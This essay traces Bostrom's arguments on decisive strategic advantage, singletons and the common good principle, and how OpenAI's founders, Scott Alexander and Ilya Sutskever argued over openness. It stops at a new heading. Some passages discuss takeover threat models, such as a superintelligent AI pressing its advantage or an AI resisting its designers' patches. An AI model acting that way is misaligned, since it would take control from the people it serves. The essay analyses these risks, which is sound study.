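# Decisive advantage and the common good in OpenAI's founding, the openness debate and the 2018 Charter

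## Background: decisive strategic advantage and the common good principle

If one AI project pulled far ahead of all the others, it might gain more power than any company or government has ever had. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued that the first project to build an AI far beyond human ability might be able to decide the future of the world, and that such a project should therefore work for all of humanity. A year later, a group of researchers and investors founded OpenAI, now the company behind ChatGPT, out of a related fear. Its leaders have since given several different answers about who should hold that power and for whose benefit.

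Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed meaning, but OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Bostrom sets a higher standard for superintelligence, which he defines as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it is good at only one thing. The definition applies regardless of how the system is built or whether it is conscious.

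A system that does most paid work better than people would count as AGI, but it might not give its owner anything like control of the world. OpenAI's promises are mostly about AGI, while Bostrom's argument is about what happens after a machine reaches human level, and above all how fast.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether anyone gets one depends heavily on the speed of the takeoff, his term for the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days (he extends this to weeks in one place), a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

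He describes the speed with a simple ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. Nobody has units for either quantity, and Bostrom treats the expression as qualitative, but it still shows how an intelligence explosion could happen. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort. After a point he calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If that effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays flat, growth is exponential. Rising recalcitrance could slow or cancel this growth. Bostrom thinks recalcitrance will probably be low around the human level, so he expects any takeoff to be explosive.

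The faster capability grows, the larger the advantage a lead of a given length provides. Suppose that two projects follow the same growth curve, six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is half a doubling ahead, which makes it about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the leader is six doublings ahead and 64 times as capable. With yearly doubling, an advantage that large would require a six-year lead. If capability doubles every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead and about 67 million times as capable.

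The figure of 67 million is not a forecast, because capability has no accepted unit and hardware, energy or ideas could run out long before the twenty-sixth doubling. The follower in this example keeps improving and reaches any given level six months after the leader. The danger is what the leader can do during those six months. It has a somewhat better product if capability doubles yearly, but if capability doubles weekly, it may have the means to stop its rival from ever catching up.

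To see how long real leads last, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed in the twentieth century, among them the atomic bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile. The second country trailed by about one month in human spaceflight, 49 months in the fission bomb and 60 months in missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. Lags like these are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. The first project would therefore almost certainly complete a fast takeoff before the second began its own. If takeoff were slow, several projects would go through it at the same time, and governments would have time to negotiate treaties, train experts and try out different rules.

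Moderate takeoffs are harder to predict, and he gives an example of his own. Two projects are again six months apart, and each needs a year to get from the human baseline to strong superintelligence, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to finish. Their takeoffs overlap, but the leader finishes in month 12 and the follower doesn't reach its crossover until month 15. A lead that seemed modest for most of the year becomes decisive because nearly all of the acceleration comes at the end.

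### Whether any project could get that far ahead

The main objection to this argument is that capabilities spread. Rivals read the papers, hire away the staff, copy the product or steal the code, and a government may tax a dominant firm, seize its assets or break it up. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) set out this view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* before arguing against it. People who hold the view say that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many competing powers. Kokotajlo notes that power did become very concentrated in that period, but there were always at least a few leading nations keeping one another in check.

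In an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) discussed whether a team with a billion-dollar budget could gain a decisive advantage. One participant argued that the team would not have to outproduce the world, since a lead in a narrow field such as military power might be enough, and that it could also steal what others produced. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied with rough estimates that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought such a firm was more likely to have its own assets seized by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. Grace added that before the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from outside it, so the rest of the world is presumably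 improving about as fast, which counts against a runaway leader.

Bostrom accepts that imitation holds a leader back, but argues that the drag need not grow as the lead grows. He compares the follower to a racing cyclist, who is sheltered from the wind only while close behind the cyclist in front. A project that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, because they depend on tools it does not have. A leader far enough ahead might also stop information from leaking or sabotage its competitors. And if the frontrunner is itself an AI system, it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to poach or bribe.

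Secrecy of this kind has worked before, at least for a while. Academic researchers discovered two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. Bostrom thinks such mathematical discoveries may resemble AI more than rockets do, since they need no new physical infrastructure.

His reply shows that a large lead could survive imitation, but not how a project would gain such a lead. To explain that, he still needs a fast final stretch. Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Kokotajlo, however, holds that even a gradual takeoff could end with one project in command.

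### From an advantage to a singleton

A project with a decisive strategic advantage might decline to use it. Bostrom compares such a project to the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only nuclear power and may have been able to dominate the world. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, favored launching or threatening a first strike. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology. Stalin refused because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

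People with a decisive strategic advantage have several reasons not to press it. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a small chance of a tenfold gain. Conspirators fear one another, because if sixty members of a group of a hundred can disenfranchise the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can later do the same to the remaining twenty-five. War also kills many people and costs a great deal of money. Bostrom thinks these concerns would restrain a superintelligent AI less. It might be willing to gamble, and if it acted as a single agent it would have no co-conspirators to fear. With a large enough technological lead, even a human government might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone. He concludes that a future power with superintelligence would be more likely to press its advantage. In the one historical case he examines at length, the leading power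 did not press its advantage, so his conclusion depends on how far AI would differ from a human government.

Such a power could create a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would be one example, and so would a democratic world republic in which elected representatives set the policy. A moral code could also qualify if nearly everyone followed it and enforced it on the rest. A singleton can contain many different people and groups pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems.

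The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers hold advanced AI and none can overrule the rest. A good singleton could end arms races and prevent other conflicts that no state can stop alone, but a bad one might be permanent. When a country today adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave, its neighbors can overtake it, and reformers can point to places that do better. Under a bad singleton, people would have nowhere else to go, no rival to overtake it, and no better example to point to. With good enough surveillance, it might face no challenge from inside either. In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton of some kind would eventually form.

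### The common good principle

The people who build a technology can be different from those who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators. The scientists answered to the military, the military to the government, and the government to the American electorate. Bostrom estimates that this electorate made up about a tenth of the world's adults. The people who benefit can be a different group from both the builders and the controllers. A small project run by an altruist could in principle share its gains with everyone, though Bostrom thinks a broad collaboration is more likely to do so.

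Near the end of the book he proposes a norm for projects of any size, which he calls the common good principle. Under this principle, anyone who builds superintelligence should do so only to benefit everyone, and should be guided by "widely shared ethical ideals".

Part of his case is moral. A project that builds superintelligence puts everyone on the planet at risk, including people who never agreed to it, so fairness requires at least that everyone shares in the gains. The rest appeals to self-interest. Competitors have less reason to fight over who comes first if they would all benefit no matter who succeeds, and a project that credibly promises to share should attract more supporters and fewer enemies.

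He also argues from the size of the prize. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it holds more than one unclaimed galaxy for each person alive. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Bostrom admits exceptions. A utilitarian may value a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one, because they could support a billion times as many happy lives. Some people want to be richer than everyone else, and no number of galaxies can satisfy all of them. And if money could one day buy a much longer life or a more powerful mind, the very rich would have a stronger reason to want more of it.

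The reason to adopt the principle early is that the bargain looks fair to everyone while nobody knows who will win. Near the end of the race, the leader can see that it would be giving up something it expects to have for itself. Someone interviewed by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, likewise argued that the value lies in spreading the expectation before anyone has a strong selfish reason to break it.

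Bostrom wanted to begin with a norm rather than a formal worldwide project. He thought such a project would be hard to set up before more people took superintelligence seriously, and that it might speed up the technology before anyone knew how to make it safe. A norm carries less of that risk. Responsible people and organizations could adopt it voluntarily, and states could later write it into law and treaty. Companies could still make ordinary profits, for instance under a "windfall clause" that shares out only profits above a very high threshold.

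If a leader becomes less interested in sharing as it nears victory, it also becomes less interested in keeping an old promise to share, which complicates the timing argument. Early adoption helps only if something makes the winner keep its promise, such as law, public expectation or the design of the organization. The principle itself provides none of these. It also does not specify who decides what benefits humanity and which ideals count as widely shared. Bostrom called his wording vague and expected others to turn it into specific requirements that outsiders could verify.

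### The control problem and the political problem

Good intentions would not be enough, because a project might fail to control the AI it had built. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom describes the control problem as how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. He distinguishes this from the political problem, which is how to reach a situation in which the people or institutions that advanced AI empowers use it for the common good.

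Solving the control problem does not solve the political problem, or vice versa. A dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would have solved the control problem, with terrible results for everyone else. A generous international consortium that lost control of its AI would have the right aims but no means of carrying them out. The common good principle directly addresses only the political problem. It could help with control indirectly, since projects that expect to share the gains have less reason to cut corners on safety to win. A measure can also help with one problem while making the other worse, and Bostrom went on to analyze openness about research as an example.

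### OpenAI in outline

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit and promised to spread AI widely. The Charter followed in April 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company, in which investors' returns had a fixed maximum and any returns above it belonged to the nonprofit. On October 28, 2025, board chair Bret Taylor announced a simpler structure in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal left Microsoft with a 27% stake. On April 26, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold its power in a decentralized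 way, and that OpenAI favored the second.

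## The 2015 case for spreading AI widely

At least two of OpenAI's founders knew Bostrom's argument before they started the organization. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter on August 3, 2014, as Pasick reported in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014). Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote in his early 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that the book was the best thing he had seen on the topic.

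The evidence about the other founders is weaker. In *Should AI Be Open?*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) wrote that a number of OpenAI's backers had read Bostrom, but he did not name most of them or explain how he knew. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, discussed a "hard takeoff" in an email of January 2016, but he was summarizing Alexander's essay, so the email shows only that he knew the essay.

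It is also hard to tell how much Musk and Altman took from the book. In the second part of his blog post, which VentureBeat quoted, Altman wrote that what happens with the first superhuman machine intelligence will be very important. Bostrom would agree, but someone worried about Google could reach the same view without reading him, and Altman's emails proposing OpenAI do not mention him. Bostrom's remedy was for whichever project came first to serve everyone, while Musk and Altman wanted to put AI itself into as many hands as possible.

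### The plan in the emails

Many of the founders' emails became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, and OpenAI published others in its own defense. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles both sets. Each side had reasons to release the messages that helped it, so the collection is not a full record, but it includes the founders' private reasoning from before the dispute.

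On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which might attract many of the top fifty or so researchers. The technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, and the researchers would be paid like employees of a successful startup. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

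Even if nobody can stop AI, it does not follow that one more group should build it. Altman also needed to believe that it matters who gets there first and that Google would be a worse winner than his own group, but he argued for neither in the email. The best evidence about Google from the period is a message Musk sent in February 2016. He wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be really bad news. He did not say where he had come across this philosophy.

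The founders gave fuller explanations in court ten years later. Musk testified that Google's co-founder Larry Page did not care enough about AI safety and had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, 2026). Altman said that the founders did not think any one person should be in charge of AGI, and that Google had seemed so far ahead that he almost didn't start OpenAI (Gold and Delouya, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026). Both men described the founding in ways that suited their side of the case, though their accounts agree about Google.

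On June 24, 2015, Altman proposed starting a group of seven to ten people to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, Pierre Omidyar of eBay and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The researchers would receive a salary and a stake in Y Combinator, so that their earnings would not depend on what they built. Musk agreed to everything the same day.

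So a future with widely distributed AI depended on a single project with a single owner, and five men from the American technology industry would settle the difficult questions, which could have been the important ones. For example, Altman expected a continuing discussion about which work the group should open-source, that is, release with its source code so that anyone can use and change it.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, raised this difficulty that December, although he could not have known about the committee of five. In remarks published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), he asked who gets to define the good outcome that OpenAI had promised for everyone. He said some of its backers were known libertarians whose views the public might not share. He also doubted that removing the profit motive would be enough to keep things from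 going wrong.

In November Altman planned a board made up of Musk, himself, Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect. The bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk's reply did not address this safeguard. He wanted the organization to be independent of Y Combinator, and he thought an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably work better, a remark that OpenAI later used against him. Three weeks before the public announcement, Altman already expected that OpenAI might make things it should not release, and he wanted a small board to decide whether to release them.

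### The announcement of December 2015

Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, sent Musk a draft of the announcement on November 22. Brockman thought it should appeal mainly to the researchers they hoped to hire. He wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group that talked about a win for humanity rather than for any one company, and he called this the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk wanted to address the general public as well, and to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

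On December 8, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent, and sent him new opening paragraphs. Altman sent back a revision about an hour later. The founders published the final text on December 11, and *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced it the same day.

| | Musk's draft | Altman's draft | Published opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to spread AI | "as broadly as possible" | "as broadly as possible" | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
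| Concentrated power | Power should not be "overly concentrated" | AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few" | Not mentioned |
| Safety | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "safely" |

In all three versions, AI should be an extension of individual human wills. The published version no longer included the explicit warning about concentration, and it limited distribution with the word "safely". Later in the announcement, the founders wrote that they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Because they did not require publication and had included the word "safely", OpenAI was free to hold things back. The founders did not say in the announcement who would judge what was safe, or mention the rule that Altman had planned.

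The word "safely" later disappeared too. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes it from OpenAI's website on December 12, but in the copy now online (OpenAI, 2015), AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Alexander's quotation, in an essay dated December 17, 2015, also lacks the word, so either OpenAI changed the line within a week or he shortened it.

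The founders plainly wrote the announcement to help with hiring, but its ideals could still be sincere. Altman had called a distributed future the safest one in a private email to Musk six months earlier.

### Why many AIs seemed safer than one

Greenspun (2023), in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*, quotes a biography of Musk that describes the founders debating over dinner whether it would be safer to have a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or a large number of independent ones. They settled on a large number, because the systems could act as checks and balances on one another. According to the biography, Musk therefore wanted OpenAI to be truly open, so that many people could build on its source code.

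The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Altman about the plan when they announced OpenAI, and Alexander quotes the conversation at length. Levy asked whether they would be helping "Dr. Evil", the villain who picks up OpenAI's work and uses it. Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman's answer, together with what else he and Musk said, amounts to this argument:

1. AI will probably surpass human intelligence.
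2. If there is only one such system, and it goes wrong or a villain gets hold of it, nothing can counteract it.
3. If everyone can have AI, and each system extends the will of its owner, then the systems will be about as well-behaved as people are.
4. Most people are good.
5. The many AIs of good people will therefore be able to stop the few that belong to bad ones.

Altman compared a world with widely shared AI to ordinary life, where the collective force of humanity restrains its bad elements. The founders wanted AI to feel like part of its user, much like the email and phone apps that already extend what people can do. Elektor Magazine concluded that such AI would be as good and as bad for humanity as people already are for each other. This ambition is fairly modest, because it doesn't require AI to be wise or benevolent so long as decent people outnumber the others.

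In March 2016 a fact-checker at Wired magazine asked whether OpenAI thought that getting advanced AI into as many hands as possible was humanity's best protection. Brockman's proposed answer was more careful than Altman's earlier one. He wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, and that OpenAI would not claim to have all the answers.

His argument depends on his condition about similar capabilities, which releasing code does not guarantee. Two people running the same program on very different computers do not have equally powerful AI. Altman also told Levy that anyone who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. Google could therefore have combined all of OpenAI's published work with its own secret work and stayed ahead.

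The argument also assumes that owners can control their AIs. If a system does not do what its owner wants, the number of good owners makes no difference. The argument also requires that defense be possible, because a thousand well-meaning people with powerful AI cannot contain one attacker whose first strike is fatal. Bostrom examined openness, including the prospect of many competing AIs, in a 2016 report. Alexander had already raised most of these problems by then.

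### Scott Alexander's objections

Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* six days after the announcement. He opens with an invented history in which a group of elites in 1920 fears that the first nation with an atomic bomb will rule the world. The group discovers a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a small mistake in assembly will blow up the hemisphere. It declares that it has defeated atomic monopoly and mails instructions to every household. Within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed. Most of the households meant no harm, but their good intentions could not limit the damage from a single mistake.

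Alexander expects the first superintelligence to be so hard to control that he would count it as a victory if anyone at all had usable control over it. He therefore thinks Dr. Evil is the wrong villain to worry about. His own example contrasts Dr. Good, who understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test for as long as it takes, with Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and doesn't think much about safety.

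Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because building an AI is quicker without testing it. Alexander had hoped that the race would be unfair, because the smartest researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good. Open-sourcing takes that advantage away. Dr. Good's team works out the principles of AI and publishes them online, but holds off on building a superintelligence until the safety work is done. Dr. Amoral downloads the findings and uses them to build one on a supercomputer without waiting. The most careless person with a big enough computer therefore determines how soon superintelligence arrives.

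How bad this is depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly, Alexander expects many systems of roughly equal strength, which people could adjust until they cooperated. The main worry would then be who controls them, and he grants that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense in that case. In a hard takeoff, a program might go from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond any human in a month. People would have hardly any time between building the first useful AI and losing control of AI entirely, so giving everyone a copy would achieve little.

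Fast growth in AI capability undermines the balance the founders relied on. Suppose that a thousand people own equally capable AIs, that ten of the owners are malicious, and that capabilities simply add up. The good owners' AIs outweigh the malicious owners' by 990 to 10. Now suppose that capability doubles every week and one malicious owner gets ten weeks ahead. That owner's AI is then 1,024 times as capable as anyone else's, which is more than all 990 good owners' AIs combined. If capability doubled every year, the same advantage would take a ten-year lead, so the founders' argument depends on capability growing at something like the slower rate.

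Alexander's reasons for expecting a hard takeoff are mostly analogies. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but humans took only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He suspects that once researchers have the basic principles, they could get from animal to human level largely by simulating more neurons, and then go further by simulating ten times as many. These analogies make a hard takeoff conceivable, but they are weak evidence about how quickly engineers will improve software. His argument doesn't require a hard takeoff to be certain, though, because he is weighing a chance of human extinction against what he considers much smaller harms.

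His other main objection is that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. Computers do what people tell them, which is often different from what people meant. Google Maps, after years of work and testing by tens of millions of users, still occasionally directed drivers off cliffs. Google could patch the program, but an AI more powerful than its designers might not accept a patch, since understanding what they had meant would not make it share their goals. The designers would have to find such faults while the system was still weak, and hope that it stayed stable as it grew. This takes a lot of careful work that Dr. Amoral can skip.

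Alexander then considers the dangers that openness might prevent and finds none of them large enough to justify the risk. Microsoft once dominated computing, but competitors overtook it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so he doubts that AI would cut off the poor. He expects a government to break up or regulate a company that was growing too strong, unless the company's AI could defeat the military before anyone had time to react. An AI that fast would mean a hard takeoff, and if it also obeyed its owner, publishing research would be dangerous because someone like Dr. Evil could use it. Alexander also considers Google taking over the world a far smaller harm than the destruction of the human race.

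This last step is too quick, because a bad singleton that lasted forever, which Bostrom had warned was possible, could be a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Alexander also relies on governments to restrain companies but says little about what would restrain a government that had the only advanced AI. His argument that concentrated power is a minor worry is therefore much less convincing than his argument against giving dangerous code to everyone, which still holds because openness would not reliably prevent a takeover in a fast takeoff either.

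One reply came from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects (*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). He expected the first human-level AI to need very large computing resources. If he was right, few people, careless or good, could have run the code they downloaded. That makes Alexander's scenario less likely, but the more AI depends on enormous computers, the less an open release can give ordinary people the comparable AIs that the founders were counting on.

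Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that nobody could yet build AI because the key ideas were missing, and that large computing clusters helped but mattered less. If he was right, publishing the ideas would give a well-equipped rival what it lacked. OpenAI's leaders changed their minds about hardware in early 2017, when they concluded that AGI would require vast amounts of it.

Alexander ended by guessing that OpenAI was an act of desperation, a gamble by careful people who saw less careful teams rushing ahead. He hoped its leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman had proposed one a month before, though Alexander could not have known this.

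### Sutskever's reply

The essay reached the founders on January 2, 2016. An unnamed correspondent sent Musk the link and warned that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied 48 minutes later.

Sutskever summarized Alexander's argument as follows: if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then by open-sourcing everything OpenAI would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one. In Alexander's version, the builder, Dr. Amoral, only has to be careless. Sutskever did not dispute the argument. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once it existed,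 but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever's position gave up much of the founders' argument, because it kept openness only while OpenAI's work was too weak to be dangerous and dropped it for the powerful systems the argument was about. Sharing the fruits of AI doesn't create the balance of power that the argument required. If only OpenAI knows how to build the most powerful AI, other people may enjoy the medicines it discovers or use it on OpenAI's terms, but they have no comparable AIs with which to act as a check if OpenAI misuses its system or loses control of it.

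With that change, the plan came close to Bostrom's common good principle, under which one project may come first as long as everyone gains. Nothing in the email suggests that Sutskever took the idea from Bostrom. His plan had the same main difficulty as the principle, since he proposed nothing that would make OpenAI share the benefits.

Becoming less open as AGI approaches also requires OpenAI to see AGI coming, which it probably could in a slow takeoff. In a hard takeoff, the case Sutskever was answering, OpenAI might already have published the crucial principles by the time anyone thought of stopping. Alexander's Dr. Good makes this mistake by publishing the ideas before pausing to do the safety work. Sutskever named no capability or date at which OpenAI would stop sharing, and Musk didn't ask for one.

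He also wrote about "the science" as if it were a single thing that OpenAI would either share or withhold. In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna argued for deciding separately about each part. She thought papers and data were less dangerous to share than code, since it is difficult to reconstruct a working system from a paper alone. Releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe, but a developer might publish the part that specifies the system's objective and withhold the part that pursues it. Outsiders could then check the AI's objective without being able to build the system. Sutskever did not discuss this kind of outside scrutiny in his email.

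### What the founders told the public

Less than a month before Sutskever's email, Levy had asked Altman whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman said he expected so, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone", as would anything else the group developed. However "open" is read, this is incompatible with Sutskever's position that the science could be withheld near AGI. The written announcement is easier to reconcile with that position because it includes the word "safely".

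By March 2016 the founders were prepared to tell Wired that OpenAI might later keep some research secret. The magazine's fact-checker had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman proposed to answer that giving it away was best in the short term, that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, and that OpenAI would in all cases give away the benefits. Musk approved the wording, which did not mention recruitment, the only reason Sutskever had given for being open in the meantime.

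The exchange became evidence when Musk sued. Fortune (2024) reported his allegation that OpenAI's closeness to Microsoft had undermined its original mission of creating open-source technology. OpenAI (2024) responded by quoting Sutskever's email and the "Yup" to show that Musk had known the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI", but it cut the quotation off just before the words about sharing everything for recruitment. At the trial in April 2026, Musk testified that "open" had stood for "open source", according to Gold and colleagues. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury there was no record of any promise to Musk to open-source everything.

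The jury sided with OpenAI in May, but the history is more complicated than either side's version. KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial include Altman's statement that OpenAI amended its founding certificate in 2022 to remove an open-source purpose, so Musk did not invent that purpose afterwards. Musk's "Yup" shows that he accepted, at least that morning, that OpenAI could stop sharing its science as it approached AGI. It doesn't show that he agreed to secrecy before that stage, since in the same email Sutskever still favored sharing everything.

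## Bostrom on openness, racing and safety

Sutskever wanted OpenAI to share its science early and stop later, but he did not examine how sharing would affect the race in the meantime. In 2016 Bostrom published a technical report on that subject, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which became a journal article in 2017. He asked whether somewhat more openness than usual would make the long-term effects of AI better or worse for the world as a whole. He knew of no earlier academic work on the question and called his answers tentative.

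Bostrom uses "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code into the public domain as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. Openness comes in degrees. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the code. A laboratory could go much further, for instance by letting outsiders listen to its research meetings through always-on microphones.

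### The near-term case for openness

Bostrom thinks almost any increase in openness is desirable in the near term, because openness probably speeds up AI progress and faster progress probably does more good than harm.

Code costs almost nothing to copy, so releasing it lets more people use it. Over a longer period, a company that cannot keep its discoveries to itself earns less from them and may spend less on research. It still has some reason to spend, because rivals need time to copy a new idea and a firm that gives away its software can sell advice on how to use it. Talented researchers also like to publish because it builds their reputations, so an open laboratory can hire better people. Sutskever had privately given the other founders this hiring advantage as a reason for openness.

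A law or custom that made every developer more open could therefore speed up progress or slow it down. A single laboratory that chooses to be open probably speeds it up, especially if it works on theory, because other companies keep the right to profit from their own ideas. Even this is uncertain, because Bostrom cites an economic model in which such openness slows growth by crowding out too much commercial research.

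In favor of faster AI progress, Bostrom points to the 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year, many of whom self-driving cars might save, and to forecasts of economic gains worth trillions of dollars. He also considers autonomous weapons, surveillance and lost jobs, but expects the gains to outweigh these harms, mostly because earlier waves of automation made people much better off in the end. This comparison is reasonable for AI that resembles earlier machines, but he does not rely on it for superintelligence.

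### How much speed matters

Whether an earlier superintelligence would be a great benefit depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, many people alive now would die for each year it was delayed. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations has much less reason to hurry, because a delay of a few years hardly changes the total well-being over the whole future, but extinction would end that future.

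If superintelligence would stop nearly all deaths, someone who cares only about people now alive should still wait another year for it when waiting lowers the chance that it kills everyone by at least about one percentage point. Someone who also cares about all future generations should wait even if the reduction in risk is far smaller.

Openness could change when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom expects safety research to be fairly open in any case, so more openness would mainly speed up the rest of AI research and leave less time to solve the control problem. But an earlier superintelligence might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He considers these effects relatively weak, because a little more openness would change the arrival date only modestly.

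Ten years later, Bostrom (2026) returned to timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only the interests of people now alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On that view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He explains in an opening note that he set aside the aim of minimizing existential risk. Yet the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), still recommends a brief pause in many cases, after developers reach AGI and before they fully deploy it. Even people who want superintelligence soon may therefore need a developer that is able to pause near the end.

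### Why a close race leaves no room for caution

Openness could remove that option. If everyone has the same algorithms, or even the same code, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so Bostrom expects more of them to be near the frontier, with smaller gaps between them.

In Bostrom's example, a team has a fully working AI but needs another six months to design, build and test its controls. If it is nine months ahead of its nearest rival, it can finish them and still be first. If shared algorithms have cut its lead to two months, the rival can overtake it four months before the controls are ready. The rival might be careful too, but the more teams there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

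This argument matters most if some of the safety work has to wait until the system is nearly finished, because developers who could do all of it in advance would not need a pause. Bostrom does not claim to know whether any of it has to wait, but a team that has lost its lead would struggle to take more time if it turned out to need it.

Safety might also make an AI less capable. Bostrom imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In the earlier example of two projects on the same growth curve, a hundredfold slowdown equals between six and seven doublings. If capability doubles every month, the leader needs a lead of almost seven months to accept the slowdown and stay in front, or almost seven years if capability doubles every year. A leader with a long enough lead could use the slower system until researchers found a better method of control or the leader persuaded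 others to keep unsafe systems switched off.

Alexander had worried that open research would help the careless Dr. Amoral. Bostrom argues that it also puts pressure on Dr. Good, who can no longer be careful without losing. The Charter's later promise to stop competing with a careful project that nears AGI first would relieve some of that pressure, because the project would have one fewer rival.

### A model of the race

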